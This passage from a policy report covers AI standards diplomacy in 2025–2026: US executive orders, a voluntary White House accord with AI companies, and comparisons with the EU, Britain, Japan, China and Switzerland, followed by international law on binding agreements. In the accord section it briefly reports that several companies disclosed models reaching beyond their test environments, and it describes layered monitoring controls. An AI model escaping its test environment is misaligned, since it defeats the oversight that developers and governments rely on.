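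Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* reports criticism of the initiative as non-binding, unfocused, centred on the United States and inconsistent in its membership, which does not include Canada or Mexico. The Bletchley Declaration and the G7 code, which the Biden administration supported, are also non-binding. Pax Silica does have funding. On 1 July the State Department invited bids for three agreements worth between $1 million and $50 million each, starting with a pilot to speed up and trace shipments through Panama's ports. That is more concrete than NIST's unfunded suggestions of 2024, but it will produce a cargo-tracking system and will not help test AI models.

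The administration also worked through the G20, one of the bodies that the action plan had criticised. As host in September 2026, the United States persuaded all members, including China and Russia, to endorse the Carolina Principles, a non-binding text favouring light regulation by existing agencies. A second text from the meeting, the G20's *The AI Prosperity Compact* (2026), opens with productivity, industry and growth. American officials were evidently willing to write common principles in a global forum when those principles discouraged new rules.

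### Voluntary access to frontier models

At home, the government was becoming more involved with the most capable models. Trump had planned to sign an order on AI and cybersecurity on 21 May 2026 but rejected the draft hours beforehand, reportedly after David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, raised concerns. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, describes the version that Trump signed on 2 June as scaled back.

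In Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), Trump gave agencies 60 days to create a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyber-attacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. Trump expressly ruled out using this part of the order to create a compulsory licence.

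*Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Ropes & Gray, described the arrangement as voluntary in form but with "significant institutional architecture". The arrangement was also the administration's first direct involvement in evaluating frontier models before release. The revocation had ended a duty to report test results, and the arrangement partly replaced it with voluntary access.

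The order fits what US officials say abroad about voluntary measures and security, but its use for international standards is limited because a foreign AI institute cannot adopt a classified threshold it has not seen. The order provides for sharing assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate" but does not mention foreign governments. Allies with close intelligence ties might get access in private, but a standards committee could not work that way.

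NIST also has a smaller role than it had under Biden. Tanner and colleagues note that the Treasury, the NSA and the US cybersecurity agency lead the work, while NIST is only consulted. They say it is unclear whether the new framework will connect to CAISI's testing or run separately. If the two stay separate, NIST, which knows how standards bodies work, may learn little from the government's most important tests.

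Even the voluntary framework was confidential. On 9 September a coalition asked Trump to publish it in a letter released by Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026). The Information, a technology news outlet, reported that in early November the administration was still refusing to release information about it. American diplomats could hardly recommend the framework as a model while outsiders could not read it.

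### The withdrawal of Anthropic's models

Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. The models became available again on 1 July. An October 2026 analysis in Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, treated the episode as evidence that the United States now licenses frontier models in practice, despite the June order's disclaimer. OpenAI had also limited the initial release of a model at the government's request.

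American diplomacy and action at home contradicted each other most clearly over access to American models. In February Kratsios had told governments that they could build on American technology and chart their own destiny. In June two leading American models became unavailable for almost three weeks, and during that time the Pax Silica partners met in Washington to endorse AI opportunity. Cameron Kerry, who co-wrote the Brookings briefing, argued in a commentary on 1 July that the embargo damaged the administration's own hopes of exporting American AI.

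The administration may have had good security reasons to act, and a government that takes dangerous capabilities seriously will sometimes have to stop a release. But foreign buyers need to know what would trigger such a step and how long it might last. The administration's approach gave them neither published criteria, which would help, nor an agreed international standard for the relevant tests, which would help more.

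NSPM-11, a presidential memorandum of 5 June, covers AI in military and intelligence work and replaced a Biden memorandum. According to Tanner and colleagues, Trump ordered agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their products, and called for the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons to be updated within 90 days. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai described the memorandum as an attempt to redefine the relationship between the government and frontier AI companies.

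Most of NSPM-11 has little to do with civilian standards, and governments everywhere treat defence separately. But US diplomats ask other countries to rely on voluntary safeguards designed by industry, and that request is less persuasive if a company can lose government contracts for insisting on its own safeguards.

### The Accord on Super Intelligence

In September the administration returned to a method that Biden had used in 2023, asking companies for voluntary pledges. On 29 September Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's SpaceX signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of control that the companies accepted:

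1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives the reports and ensures that the company fixes the problems.

The companies also promised to prevent their models from hacking into systems, after Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had each disclosed incidents in which models reached beyond their test environments. These are AI safety commitments by any ordinary definition, although the administration behind them had removed the word "safety" from the name of its own institute.

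The Accord had no deadlines until the White House announced several on 3 December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and "aim to" hold a board committee meeting.

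By the five questions, this is better drafted than most of the 2024 strategy. It names the actors, most of the products and the dates, and outsiders should be able to find out whether a company has hired an auditor. It is weaker on substance because each company writes its own "minimum internal standards" and, as Stan points out, the auditors have no deadline for finishing. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, makes the broader criticism that the companies can still define the scope and scale of their own oversight. "Morally binding" is Trump's description of the Accord, which has no legal force.

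The Accord could support American diplomacy as the 2023 pledges did when they fed into the G7 code. It is a short text that leading companies have accepted, and Executive Order 14320 already calls for the spread of American "governance models". But the G7 code is the sort of document that the action plan disparaged, and G7 leaders did not mention the process behind it in their June 2026 texts. Diplomats would have to explain why new voluntary commitments deserved more loyalty than the old ones.

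The companies also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. Texts from a closed group of six companies would not count as international standards, but the companies could submit them to ISO and IEC as a first draft of one, which other countries could then change.

On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". NIST had listed shared terminology among the most urgent subjects for international standards. American officials now have to use one term at home and another in committees whose published standards define "artificial intelligence".

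### Could Congress make the commitments last?

Executive Orders 14179, 14320 and 14409 contain the same limits on funding and enforcement as Biden's order, and a later president can revoke them just as quickly. A statute would be harder to undo, because repeal normally needs a majority in both houses of Congress and the president's signature.

Requirements written into law can survive a change of president, but a new administration may still change the policy behind them. The White House published its August 2026 science and technology strategy because the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 requires one after each National Security Strategy, but the law left the new administration free to decide its contents. Congress also wrote the State Department's cyber bureau into law in 2022. The bureau survived the 2025 reorganisation, but it was moved within the department and given a different policy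 to promote.

In April 2025 Senator Marsha Blackburn introduced S.1269, which went to the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation (U.S. Senate, 2025). The bill would require NIST and the State Department to "encourage and enable United States participation" in developing standards for AI and other critical technologies. Its stated purpose, American leadership in technical standards, would suit either administration, but the bill would not require diplomats to seek safety standards in particular.

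A wider federal AI law could help diplomats indirectly. In June 2026 the law firm Pillsbury (2026) reported on a bipartisan discussion draft, an earlier stage than a bill, that would create a federal framework for governing AI and temporarily override some state laws. If Congress passed binding rules, American officials could offer other governments a domestic law as a model, which they could not do in 2024.

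There is a good case for leaving AI diplomacy to the president, who leads negotiations with other governments and has less room to bargain when a statute fixes the US position. AI also changes quickly. A law passed in 2024 might have committed the United States to testing methods that NIST considered immature, while Trump could respond to new cyber capabilities in 2026 with an order that took effect immediately. Voters were also able to judge the revocation in advance, because the 2024 Republican platform promised to repeal Biden's order.

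Policy reversals mainly harm work that takes a long time. An ISO/IEC project can last three years or more, and before funding an expert for that long, an employer needs some confidence that the government will still care about the work when it ends. Foreign governments face the same problem. An official who began promoting the G7 code with American encouragement in May 2024 would have read Washington's complaint about vague codes of conduct fourteen months later. Trump dropped the draft order hours before he was due to sign it, which suggests that even people inside the administration cannot always predict its policy.

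Congress would do best to set the resources in law and leave the negotiating positions to the president. It could fund a set number of government and academic experts in standards bodies for five years, name the office responsible, and require a public report every year on what the experts proposed and how the votes went. Such a law could have kept the experts in the committees after January 2025, and it would have replaced the progress report that lapsed with Biden's order. No American law can secure the votes of other countries' standards bodies, and a president hostile to the G7 code could still have dropped it.

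## How do other governments write AI standards into their foreign policy?

American promises on AI standards changed with the president because they depended on executive orders. The European Union can cite a law, Britain relies on a testing institute, and Japan promotes a G7 process that it started. China has proposed an international organisation and is now setting it up. Switzerland uses its position as host of the bodies where much of the standards work takes place. All five use loose language about standards, so the laws, institutions and processes behind a promise are often a better guide to its value than the wording.

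### The European Union

The European Commission and the EU's foreign-policy chief jointly issued the EU's main text on the subject, *An International Digital Strategy for the European Union*, on 5 June 2025. Its three objectives are to make European technology companies more competitive, to provide a high level of security for the EU and its partners, and to influence global digital governance and standards. Like the American strategy of 2024, it guides the officials of the body that issued it and gives other states no legal rights.

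The Commission calls standardisation "a key tool to advance its goals". It wants to use Europe's standards system to gain influence in international bodies, and to encourage small European companies to take part in them. It singles out only ITU in this passage, which is a little odd given ITU's narrow remit on AI.

On AI itself, the Commission promises that "the EU" will "support the establishment of a global level playing field for trustworthy AI". "The EU" could mean the Commission, its diplomats or the 27 member states, and the Commission does not specify what they will produce, by when, or what happens if they fail. The planned actions on AI are more definite but have little to do with standards. They include supporting AI Factories (computing centres for AI developers) in partner countries and working out how AI can serve EU foreign and defence policy. The Commission names common standards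 as an aim for quantum technology and 6G mobile networks, but not in its paragraph on AI.

Its most practical idea is for the Commission to explore mutual recognition agreements for the Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security rules for digital products. Under such an agreement, each side accepts the other's conformity assessments, so manufacturers don't have to pay for the same checks twice. That would help exporters more than another declaration of shared principles, but the Commission has only promised to "explore the potential" of these agreements, which doesn't commit it to signing any.

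The EU also has a binding AI law, the AI Act, which applies to foreign companies that sell AI systems in the EU. The EU still needs diplomacy because the law does not cover a system sold only in Brazil or Indonesia, where a European company that has paid to comply may compete with one that has not. The law also does not stop someone outside the EU from using a model released elsewhere to attack European networks.

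Trade law gives the EU another reason to care about what ISO and IEC decide. World Trade Organization rules require governments to base technical regulations on relevant international standards, unless those standards would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate aim. If ISO and IEC adopted a standard weaker than the AI Act, the EU might have to justify its stricter rules. The EU can influence a standard more easily while the committee is still writing it.

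The Commission can do more than persuade countries that hope to join the EU, because candidates must adopt EU law before they become members. It describes trade agreements and funds for Ukraine, Moldova and the Western Balkans as steps towards the EU's digital market. A rule that the EU promotes in these countries can therefore become binding domestic law, and American diplomats have no comparable way to achieve this.

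In the strategy, the Commission names the EU's laws on online platforms, digital competition, data protection and product cybersecurity, but not the AI Act. It may have wanted to present AI as a matter of investment, and it was also under pressure at home to delay parts of the Act. It is unlikely to have been trying to avoid offending Washington, since American officials disliked the platform law at least as much.

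Tanner and colleagues report that in 2026 the EU postponed the AI Act's obligations for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, by 16 months, while the Act's transparency rules took effect on 2 August. European diplomats are therefore promoting some rules that companies in Europe do not yet have to follow. A partner that had copied the original timetable would now have those rules in force before the EU does.

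The commercial side of the strategy resembles American policy. The Commission plans a "Tech Business Offer" that would combine connectivity, public digital infrastructure, AI and software into packages for partner countries, with help from development banks and export credit agencies. Trump ordered his own programme of AI export packages seven weeks later. In both cases, buyers are likely to adopt some of the seller's technical standards along with the technology, even if their diplomats object to them.

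The EU ratified the Council of Europe's treaty on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law on 15 May 2026, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. This was a firmer commitment than Pax Silica, which the EU joined a month later. In July, at the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, the Commission's representative warned against a race to the bottom. Other governments could fairly have asked how the delay to the AI Act fitted with that warning.

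A new Commission could replace the strategy with another document, but to change the AI Act it would need the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states' ministers. Even so, a statute can be changed quickly when most governments want it to be. The Commission proposed the delay in November 2025 and had it in place by the following summer.

### Britain

Britain's fullest statement of technology diplomacy is the International Technology Strategy, which the foreign ministry and the technology ministry published in March 2023. Its six priorities include international partnerships, governance based on British values, and national security. The Conservative government that wrote it lost office in July 2024.

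Labour's main AI document, the AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025, is mostly about computing power, data, skills and getting people to use AI. Its 50 recommendations include continued support for the AI Safety Institute and investment in assurance, which means checking whether AI systems work as claimed. Both could help Britain in standards work, but the plan commits Britain to little on international AI standards.

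British diplomacy on AI depends more on the AI Security Institute than on either document. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced that the AI Safety Institute would take this new name on 14 February 2025 at the Munich Security Conference, in front of defence and foreign ministers. Three days earlier, Britain and the United States had declined to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit. The new name suited a government that wanted to keep working with the Trump administration.

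Britain's AI Security Institute is one of the few government teams that can test frontier models, which gives other countries a practical reason to cooperate with Britain. The institute has signed agreements with counterparts in the United States, Canada and Singapore. It also provides the secretariat for the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review written by experts from many countries. In December 2025 Britain became coordinator of the international network of AI institutes. The members dropped "safety" from the network's name at the same time and now describe their work as measurement, evaluation and science.

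The institute can also spread its methods without going through a standards committee. In May 2024 it released Inspect, free software for testing AI models. Companies and foreign institutes that use Inspect set up their tests in a format that British officials designed, and results become easier to compare as more people use it. Releasing software is much faster than the ISO/IEC procedure, but Inspect only helps people run tests and doesn't set a pass mark.

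Britain works on formal standards through the British Standards Institution, a private body that represents it in ISO and IEC. It also took its code of practice on AI cyber security to ETSI, a European standards body for telecommunications and digital technology. The AI Standards Hub, which the Alan Turing Institute has run with two partners since 2022, helps companies and civil society groups join standards committees. *AI standardization and foreign policy* argues that standards bodies in general cannot fill gaps left by political institutions, a problem the Hub addresses. Britain has left a large gap because its government has discussed binding rules for the most powerful models without settling what they should require.

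Britain's promises are clearest under the five questions when the institute itself must act, since outsiders can check whether it has published a tool or run a joint test. They are less secure when they depend on another government. In September 2025 Britain and the United States signed a non-binding technology agreement under which their institutes would work together on measurement and standards for AI models. In December the United States suspended work on the agreement because of trade disputes unrelated to AI.

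The institute also has a weak basis in domestic law. Ministers created it, and later changed its name and focus, without an act of Parliament. Labour promised in its 2024 manifesto to regulate the companies developing the most powerful models, but it had published no bill by the end of 2025. A new government could close the institute by administrative decision, though it would lose a lot, particularly access to companies and allies that took years to build. Britain's plans for its G20 presidency in 2027 are another reason to keep the staff.

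### Japan

Japan chaired the G7 in 2023 and used the position to start the Hiroshima AI process, which produced the code of conduct that the Biden administration later promoted. Promoting the process has been a main aim of Japan's AI diplomacy since. In May 2024 Prime Minister Fumio Kishida launched a Friends Group of 49 countries and regions that support it. The OECD runs a reporting system in which companies describe how they apply the code.

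The process gives Japan more influence than its AI companies alone would. In 2023 the American government relied on company pledges, while the European Union was completing a law. Japan offered a non-binding text that both could accept, and argued for interoperability, meaning that national rules may differ as long as companies can comply with several sets of them without starting again for each one. Interoperability helps Japanese exporters, who sell in both markets.

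Japan has since given this policy some support in law through the AI Promotion Act, which parliament passed in May 2025. The act directs the government to write guidelines in line with international norms and to take an active part in making those norms. Japanese officials help write the international text and then use it as a basis for domestic guidance, which is partly the reverse of the Biden administration's approach of taking domestic pledges abroad.

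The Act assigns the work to the state but sets no deadline or target number of standards or meetings. It also contains no fines for companies that ignore the guidelines. Other governments can at least count the members of the Friends Group and the companies that submit reports. These figures measure support for the process, but they don't show that anyone has made a model safer.

Kishida left office in October 2024, and his successors Shigeru Ishiba and Sanae Takaichi kept the Hiroshima process in Japan's foreign policy. All three belong to the same party, so this is only modest evidence that the policy would survive a real change of government. The greater danger is that the other G7 members, who were also original signatories, will stop supporting the process and leave Japan to promote it without them. Tanner and colleagues note that an update to the reporting system came out alongside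 the G7 digital ministers' meeting in May 2026, but G7 leaders left the process out of their texts in June.

Japan has alternatives to the G7. It signed the Council of Europe's AI convention on 11 February 2025, although the Dutch Treaty Database lists no Japanese ratification, and it can keep working in ISO and IEC. Neither route gives Japan the leading role it had in 2023.

### China

China published its Global AI Governance Action Plan on 26 July 2025, three days after Trump's action plan. Its 13 points cover much more than safety, including energy, data and the use of AI in industry. The point on standards backs ITU, ISO and IEC and calls for faster work on technical standards for safety, industry and ethics. Another calls for risk assessment, systems for testing AI, and sharing information about threats.

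China's plan is more specific about safety than the EU's strategy, but less clear about who should act. China addresses it to all parties and doesn't assign the standards work to any Chinese ministry or set any dates. Any government could therefore endorse the plan without starting the work itself.

According to Tanner and colleagues, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology launched an initiative on evaluating foundation models, the general-purpose models on which many AI products run, at ITU's AI for Good summit in July 2026. The academy, a research body under China's industry ministry, invited organisations around the world to pool their testing resources. Like Britain's approach, the initiative could lead people who share tools and tests to propose them later as standards.

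#### The World AI Cooperation Organization

On the same day as the action plan, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance* described it as a body for shaping global AI standards and reported that Li warned developing countries about an AI "monopoly". President Xi Jinping promoted the idea at the next APEC summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. In June 2026, the government discussed preparations for WAICO when it presented a white paper on global governance, according to Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026).

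Twenty-nine countries signed WAICO's founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, 2026) describes WAICO as "an independent intergovernmental international organization" headquartered in Shanghai. Its stated aim is to promote cooperation and governance so that AI develops in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". By comparison, the G7 process has no legal existence of its own and depends on whichever country holds the chair.

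Official accounts mention few duties for members, and none mentions a duty to test models, adopt a safety standard or change domestic law. Yicai's *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作* (2026), a Chinese business news report based on state television, says the agreement covers purposes, principles, functions, structure, decision-making and membership. It adds that joining will not affect a country's cooperation with others or place "unnecessary" constraints on its AI development. Members would therefore agree mainly to belong to an organisation and follow its procedures.

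RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), published by a communications body of former Soviet states, lists "Harmonizing technical standards" first among WAICO's functions, ahead of making AI systems work together and supporting open-source software. But standards are not among the three priorities Yicai reports for WAICO's work, which are training and access to technology for developing countries, practical cooperation between industries, and support for the UN's role. WAICO may take up standards later, or leave them to ITU and ISO, which the action plan already supports.

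WAICO has an open invitation to new members, so if it does write standards, it could argue, unlike the G7, that they count as international standards under WTO rules. It would have to show that every WTO member can join on fair terms and that it worked openly and by consensus. Established bodies would probably contest the claim.

Chinese lawmakers ratified the WAICO agreement on 6 November 2026, Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026) reports. Three days later a foreign ministry spokesman said that China was the first to ratify and that 38 countries were now founding members. Founding members have signed the agreement but have not necessarily completed their own approval procedures. *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* (曹 and 孙, 2026) quotes the spokesman as still speaking of preparations to set the organisation up. Agreements of this kind normally take effect only after several ratifications, so WAICO's was probably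 not yet in force in early December.

The signatories have varied political alignments. The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* names Russia, Belarus, Cuba and Venezuela, but also Brazil and Serbia. Kazakhstan signed three weeks after joining the American-led Pax Silica. Fudan University lists seven more countries that signed on 31 July, including Vietnam, Iran and Georgia. Georgia had already signed the Council of Europe's AI convention in 2024, and both Georgia and Serbia are candidates for EU membership. Governments that expect to import most of their AI have good reason to keep several suppliers and forums available, and none of these commitments is demanding enough to make them choose between them.

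WAICO's emphasis on training and access also matches what many governments want. Before the UN dialogue in July, organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions on what it should discuss. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. An organisation that offers training and technology will therefore attract ministries more easily than one that offers safety tests. WAICO could still help with safety if its training produces engineers who can join standards committees, but its published priorities do not commit it to this.

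At the launch, Xi called WAICO "an important milestone in the history of AI development", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, described it as a natural development of an initiative that Xi had proposed in 2023. China is unlikely to abandon a project so closely tied to its president while Xi remains in power, and the ratification also makes it harder to leave quietly. But neither protects WAICO's safety work, which China could reduce to almost nothing without leaving.

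China has had binding rules for public generative AI services since August 2023, so its diplomats can point to domestic regulation when they talk about safe AI. However, some of the rules concern political content, and many of the countries China hopes to persuade would not accept those as safety standards.

### Switzerland

Switzerland hosts the headquarters of ISO, IEC and ITU in Geneva, though with about nine million people it has no power to set the terms of the global AI market. In November 2020 its government, the Federal Council, adopted a Digital Foreign Policy Strategy for 2021 to 2024, whose aims included strengthening Geneva as a centre for digital governance. Digital policy has since become part of the general foreign-policy strategy for 2024 to 2027.

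The Federal Council also adopted guidelines on AI for the federal administration in 2020, which tell officials to take an active part in shaping international AI governance. "Take an active part" is a weak verb by the five questions, but Swiss officials have found many occasions to do so. Switzerland co-convened ITU's AI for Good summit in July 2026, the same week Geneva hosted the UN dialogue for all 193 member states. A small delegation can meet more standards officials at these events in a few days than it could visit separately in a year.

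Hosting gives Switzerland information, contacts and a reputation for fairness. These help in arranging a compromise, but not much if the large countries do not want one. Hosting does not bring extra votes in ISO or IEC, and the staff of an international organisation do not work for its host country.

Switzerland's firmest promise concerns the Council of Europe's AI convention, whose negotiating committee had a Swiss chair, Thomas Schneider. In February 2025 the Federal Council decided that Switzerland would ratify the convention and change its laws where necessary, without copying the EU's AI Act. It told the justice ministry to work with other ministries to prepare a draft law for public consultation by the end of 2026. Because this instruction specifies who must act, what they must produce and by when, it meets more of the five tests than anything in the EU's strategy or China's action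 plan. But the convention sets general principles on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, so Switzerland could implement it fully without agreeing to any technical standard for testing models.

Once parliament has approved such a treaty and the laws to implement it, a later government cannot easily undo the decision. Swiss voters can also demand a referendum on such legislation. That slows the process, but a commitment that has survived it is fairly secure. Switzerland also has fewer sudden policy changes than most countries because the same parties usually share power for many years.

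An EU member such as the Netherlands cannot offer other countries its own AI law, because the main rules come from the EU, but it can still choose its own partners, as it did when it joined Pax Silica. Switzerland has more freedom to write its own rules. But Swiss companies that sell AI systems in the EU must follow the AI Act, so for many of them European standards will matter more than the Federal Council's decisions.

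### How the five compare

The table shows the priorities that each government's documents and actions emphasise most, though all five would say they care about safety, security and trade. The last column concerns the domestic decision. Britain and Japan also depend heavily on foreign partners, who could make a promise worthless without any change of government in London or Tokyo.

| Government | Standards bodies it favours | What comes first | Law or decision behind the promise | How easily a new government could drop it |
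|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | CEN-CENELEC (the European standards bodies) at home; ITU, ISO and IEC abroad | Market access, linked to fundamental rights | The AI Act | The strategy easily; the law only with Parliament and member states |
| Britain | ISO and IEC; ETSI for AI cyber security | Security | A ministerial decision to create the institute | Easily in law, at some cost in expertise and contacts |
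| Japan | ISO and IEC, with the OECD for company reports | Market access through compatible rules, alongside safety | The AI Promotion Act of 2025 | The Hiroshima process easily; the general duty to cooperate only by changing the Act |
| China | ITU, ISO and IEC; possibly WAICO later | Market access and technology for developing countries | The Action Plan and the ratification of the WAICO agreement | The plan easily; WAICO only by leaving a treaty organisation |
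| Switzerland | ISO, IEC and ITU, all in Geneva | None of the three; human rights and Geneva's role as host | The Federal Council's 2025 decision to ratify the Council of Europe convention | Fairly easily before ratification; with difficulty afterwards |

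## When is a promise between governments legally binding?

Most promises in national strategies and summit texts have no legal force, but China has now ratified one treaty on AI and the European Union has ratified another. Treaties can be hard to tell from non-binding texts by appearance. Judges have ruled that a signed "convention" was not a treaty and that the signed minutes of a meeting were a treaty.

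The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) defines a treaty as an agreement between states "in written form and governed by international law", whatever its title and however many documents it fills. Lawyers argue mostly about the phrase "governed by international law". Two governments that sign a loan contract under English law have made a binding agreement but not a treaty. A statement of shared hopes is usually neither, because the governments signing it do not intend to create legal duties.

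### How judges look for intention

A text is a treaty only if the governments intended it to be legally binding. The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's court for disputes between states, gave the fullest recent account of this rule in *Land and Maritime Delimitation and Sovereignty over Islands (Gabon/Equatorial Guinea)* (2025). Gabon had asked the court to uphold a border "Convention" that Gabon said the two countries' presidents had signed in the city of Bata in 1974.

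The judges looked for an intention to be bound in the terms of the text, the circumstances in which the governments drew it up, and what they did afterwards. The text transferred territory and drew a sea border, as a treaty would, but one article and a closing note seemed to make those steps depend on further agreements. The circumstances did not help them decide, because nobody could produce a record of the meeting.

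The later conduct of Gabon and Equatorial Guinea decided the case. They never carried out the Bata text, and they negotiated over the same borders between 1979 and 2003 without either invoking it. When Gabon protested in 1999 against Equatorial Guinea's decree on the sea border, it did not mention the text. The ICJ concluded that neither government had considered itself bound.

In two older cases, by contrast, the ICJ did find a binding agreement. In 1994 it held that minutes signed by the foreign ministers of Qatar and Bahrain were an international agreement. Bahrain's minister said he had never meant to make one, but the court relied on the text he had signed, which listed commitments his government had accepted. In 2017 the court held that a memorandum of understanding between Kenya and Somalia was a treaty, partly because the memorandum had a clause on its entry into force.

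These cases matter for AI because officials produce so many memoranda and meeting records on it. If the text sets out firm commitments, a government cannot rely on the document's modest title or the minister's private intentions to avoid being bound.

### What the wording shows

Foreign ministries try to avoid such disputes by wording texts to show whether they intend to be legally bound. The British government does this fairly systematically, and many others have similar practices.

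| Feature | Common in a treaty | Common in a non-binding text |
|---|---|---|
| Main verbs | "shall", "agree", "undertake" | "will", "should", "intend to" |
| Name for those who sign | "Parties" | "Participants" |
| Start | "enter into force" | "come into effect" |
| Disputes | Sometimes a court or arbitration | Consultation between the participants |
| Statement of legal status | Often none | Often a clause that the text creates no legal obligations |

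"Will" is the least reliable word in the table. British officials regard it as a non-binding alternative to "shall", while American lawyers are more wary of it because it can express a firm duty in ordinary English. "Intend to" is safer for a government that wants no legal obligation.

In the United States, the federal regulation *Coordination, Reporting and Publication of International Agreements* (eCFR, 2023) sets the tests for whether an agreement is legally binding. Officials must ask whether the parties are states, state agencies or intergovernmental organisations, whether they intend to be bound, whether the subject is significant, and whether the terms are precise enough to judge if they have been carried out. Officials also consider the document's form, but a missing signature block or an unusual title does not settle the question.

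The regulation gives "help develop a more viable world economic system" as an example of a promise too vague to be legally binding. The invented promise from earlier, "We will support the development of international standards for safe AI", would fail for the same reason. But a vague promise can still be binding. The eCFR notes that two very general articles of the UN Charter, on promoting economic progress and human rights, bind states because the states intended them to.

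An American agency can also bind the United States. If a memorandum between NIST and a foreign institute met the tests, it would be an international agreement even if no ambassador or minister had signed it. Agencies must therefore consult the State Department before concluding an international agreement, and the department's lawyers decide which texts qualify.

### Registration with the UN

Article 102 of the UN Charter requires UN members to register their treaties with the UN Secretariat, which publishes them. An unregistered treaty still binds the states that made it, but they cannot invoke it before the ICJ or any other UN body.

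Registration is useful evidence that at least one government considered a text binding, but it does not settle the question, because the UN Secretariat does not rule on whether a text is a treaty. Gabon registered the Bata text in 2004, thirty years after its supposed signing, and still lost its case. Anyone unsure whether an AI memorandum is binding should search the UN's treaty collection, but should also look for the other side's view.

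### Promises by a single government

A government can occasionally bind itself without any agreement. In 1973 Australia and New Zealand asked the ICJ to stop France from testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere over the South Pacific. While the cases were pending, the French president and his ministers publicly announced that the 1974 atmospheric tests would be the last. France had made no agreement with either country and refused to take part in the proceedings. In the *Nuclear Tests* judgments of December 1974, the court held by nine votes to six that these statements were a binding promise to the world, so it had nothing left to decide.

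The judges have since applied this idea cautiously. In 1986 they considered a statement by Mali's president, who had told a news agency that Mali would accept a commission's findings on its border with Burkina Faso. They found that it created no legal duty, because the two countries could easily have made an ordinary agreement instead. In 2006 the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, summarised the rules in guiding principles. A declaration binds a state only if its terms are clear and specific, and if its scope is in doubt, it is read narrowly. Heads of state, heads of government and foreign ministers can always make a binding declaration, while other officials need authority to do so on the subject concerned.

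No AI promise described so far comes close to meeting these conditions. As secretary of state, Blinken had the rank to bind the United States when he launched the 2024 strategy, but promises to "continue to work on" a code or to build "enhanced capacity" are not clear or specific enough. Kratsios's offer of "real AI sovereignty" in New Delhi was even vaguer, and as a science adviser he would also have needed authority to make a binding commitment.

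A head of government could still come close to making a binding promise by accident. Suppose a president announced that the country would not allow the release of any model above a stated level of capability without an outside test, and that other states could rely on this. The announcement would resemble the French statements in being precise and public. Adding that the policy could change would reduce the risk of making it binding.

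### The International Law Commission's current project

The Commission is trying to clarify the line between treaties and non-binding agreements. It took up the subject in 2023 and provisionally adopted five draft conclusions in 2026. Fife (2026), who chaired the drafting committee, explains its choices in *Non-legally binding international agreements*.

The draft defines a non-binding agreement as a written agreement that "as such" creates no rights or obligations under international law. The Commission included agreements made by government agencies, so the definition would cover a memorandum between two AI institutes. It excluded agreements with private bodies, so the definition would not cover the testing agreements that CAISI has signed with AI companies.

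The most practical question was how much weight to give a clause that declares an agreement non-binding. The Commission's rapporteur, Mathias Forteau, proposed calling such a clause "sufficient" to show what the governments intended, but the Commission changed this to "normally sufficient". Fife gives the example of a text that has such a clause but also one for settling disputes, which would make little sense if nobody had legal duties. He also mentions the problem that a single term can have different meanings in different countries' practice.

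Members disagreed about whether the clause should create a presumption that the agreement is not binding, which anyone arguing otherwise would have to overcome. Opponents said that a presumption would conflict with the Commission's rule of weighing all the evidence together, and that it would let governments write firm duties and then disown them. The opponents have the better argument in principle, but the choice would make no difference for most AI texts, because the clause agrees with the rest of the wording.

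Santalova (2026), in *The 77th Session of the ILC through the Eyes of Research Assistants*, describes two regional codes of conduct against piracy that state they are non-binding except for a single provision, on mutual assistance in one code and consultations in the other. Forteau had written that a binding provision turns the whole text into a treaty, but he promised to address these exceptions in his commentary. An AI memorandum could easily have the same structure, with non-binding promises about standards and one binding clause on keeping test results confidential.

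Non-binding agreements can still have legal effects. They can help show how states understand an existing treaty, contribute to customary law (rules that come from what states do and accept as law), or serve as a step towards a new treaty. For example, if the parties to an AI treaty issued a non-binding statement on what "reliable" AI means, a court could use it to interpret the treaty.

The Commission's work is unfinished. Santalova reports that in 2027 Forteau will propose a list of signs of intention, along with conclusions on legal effects. Some Commission members warned against relying too heavily on the Bata case, where the question was whether the text was a treaty or only a draft of one.

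### Treaties, executive agreements and non-binding texts in the United States

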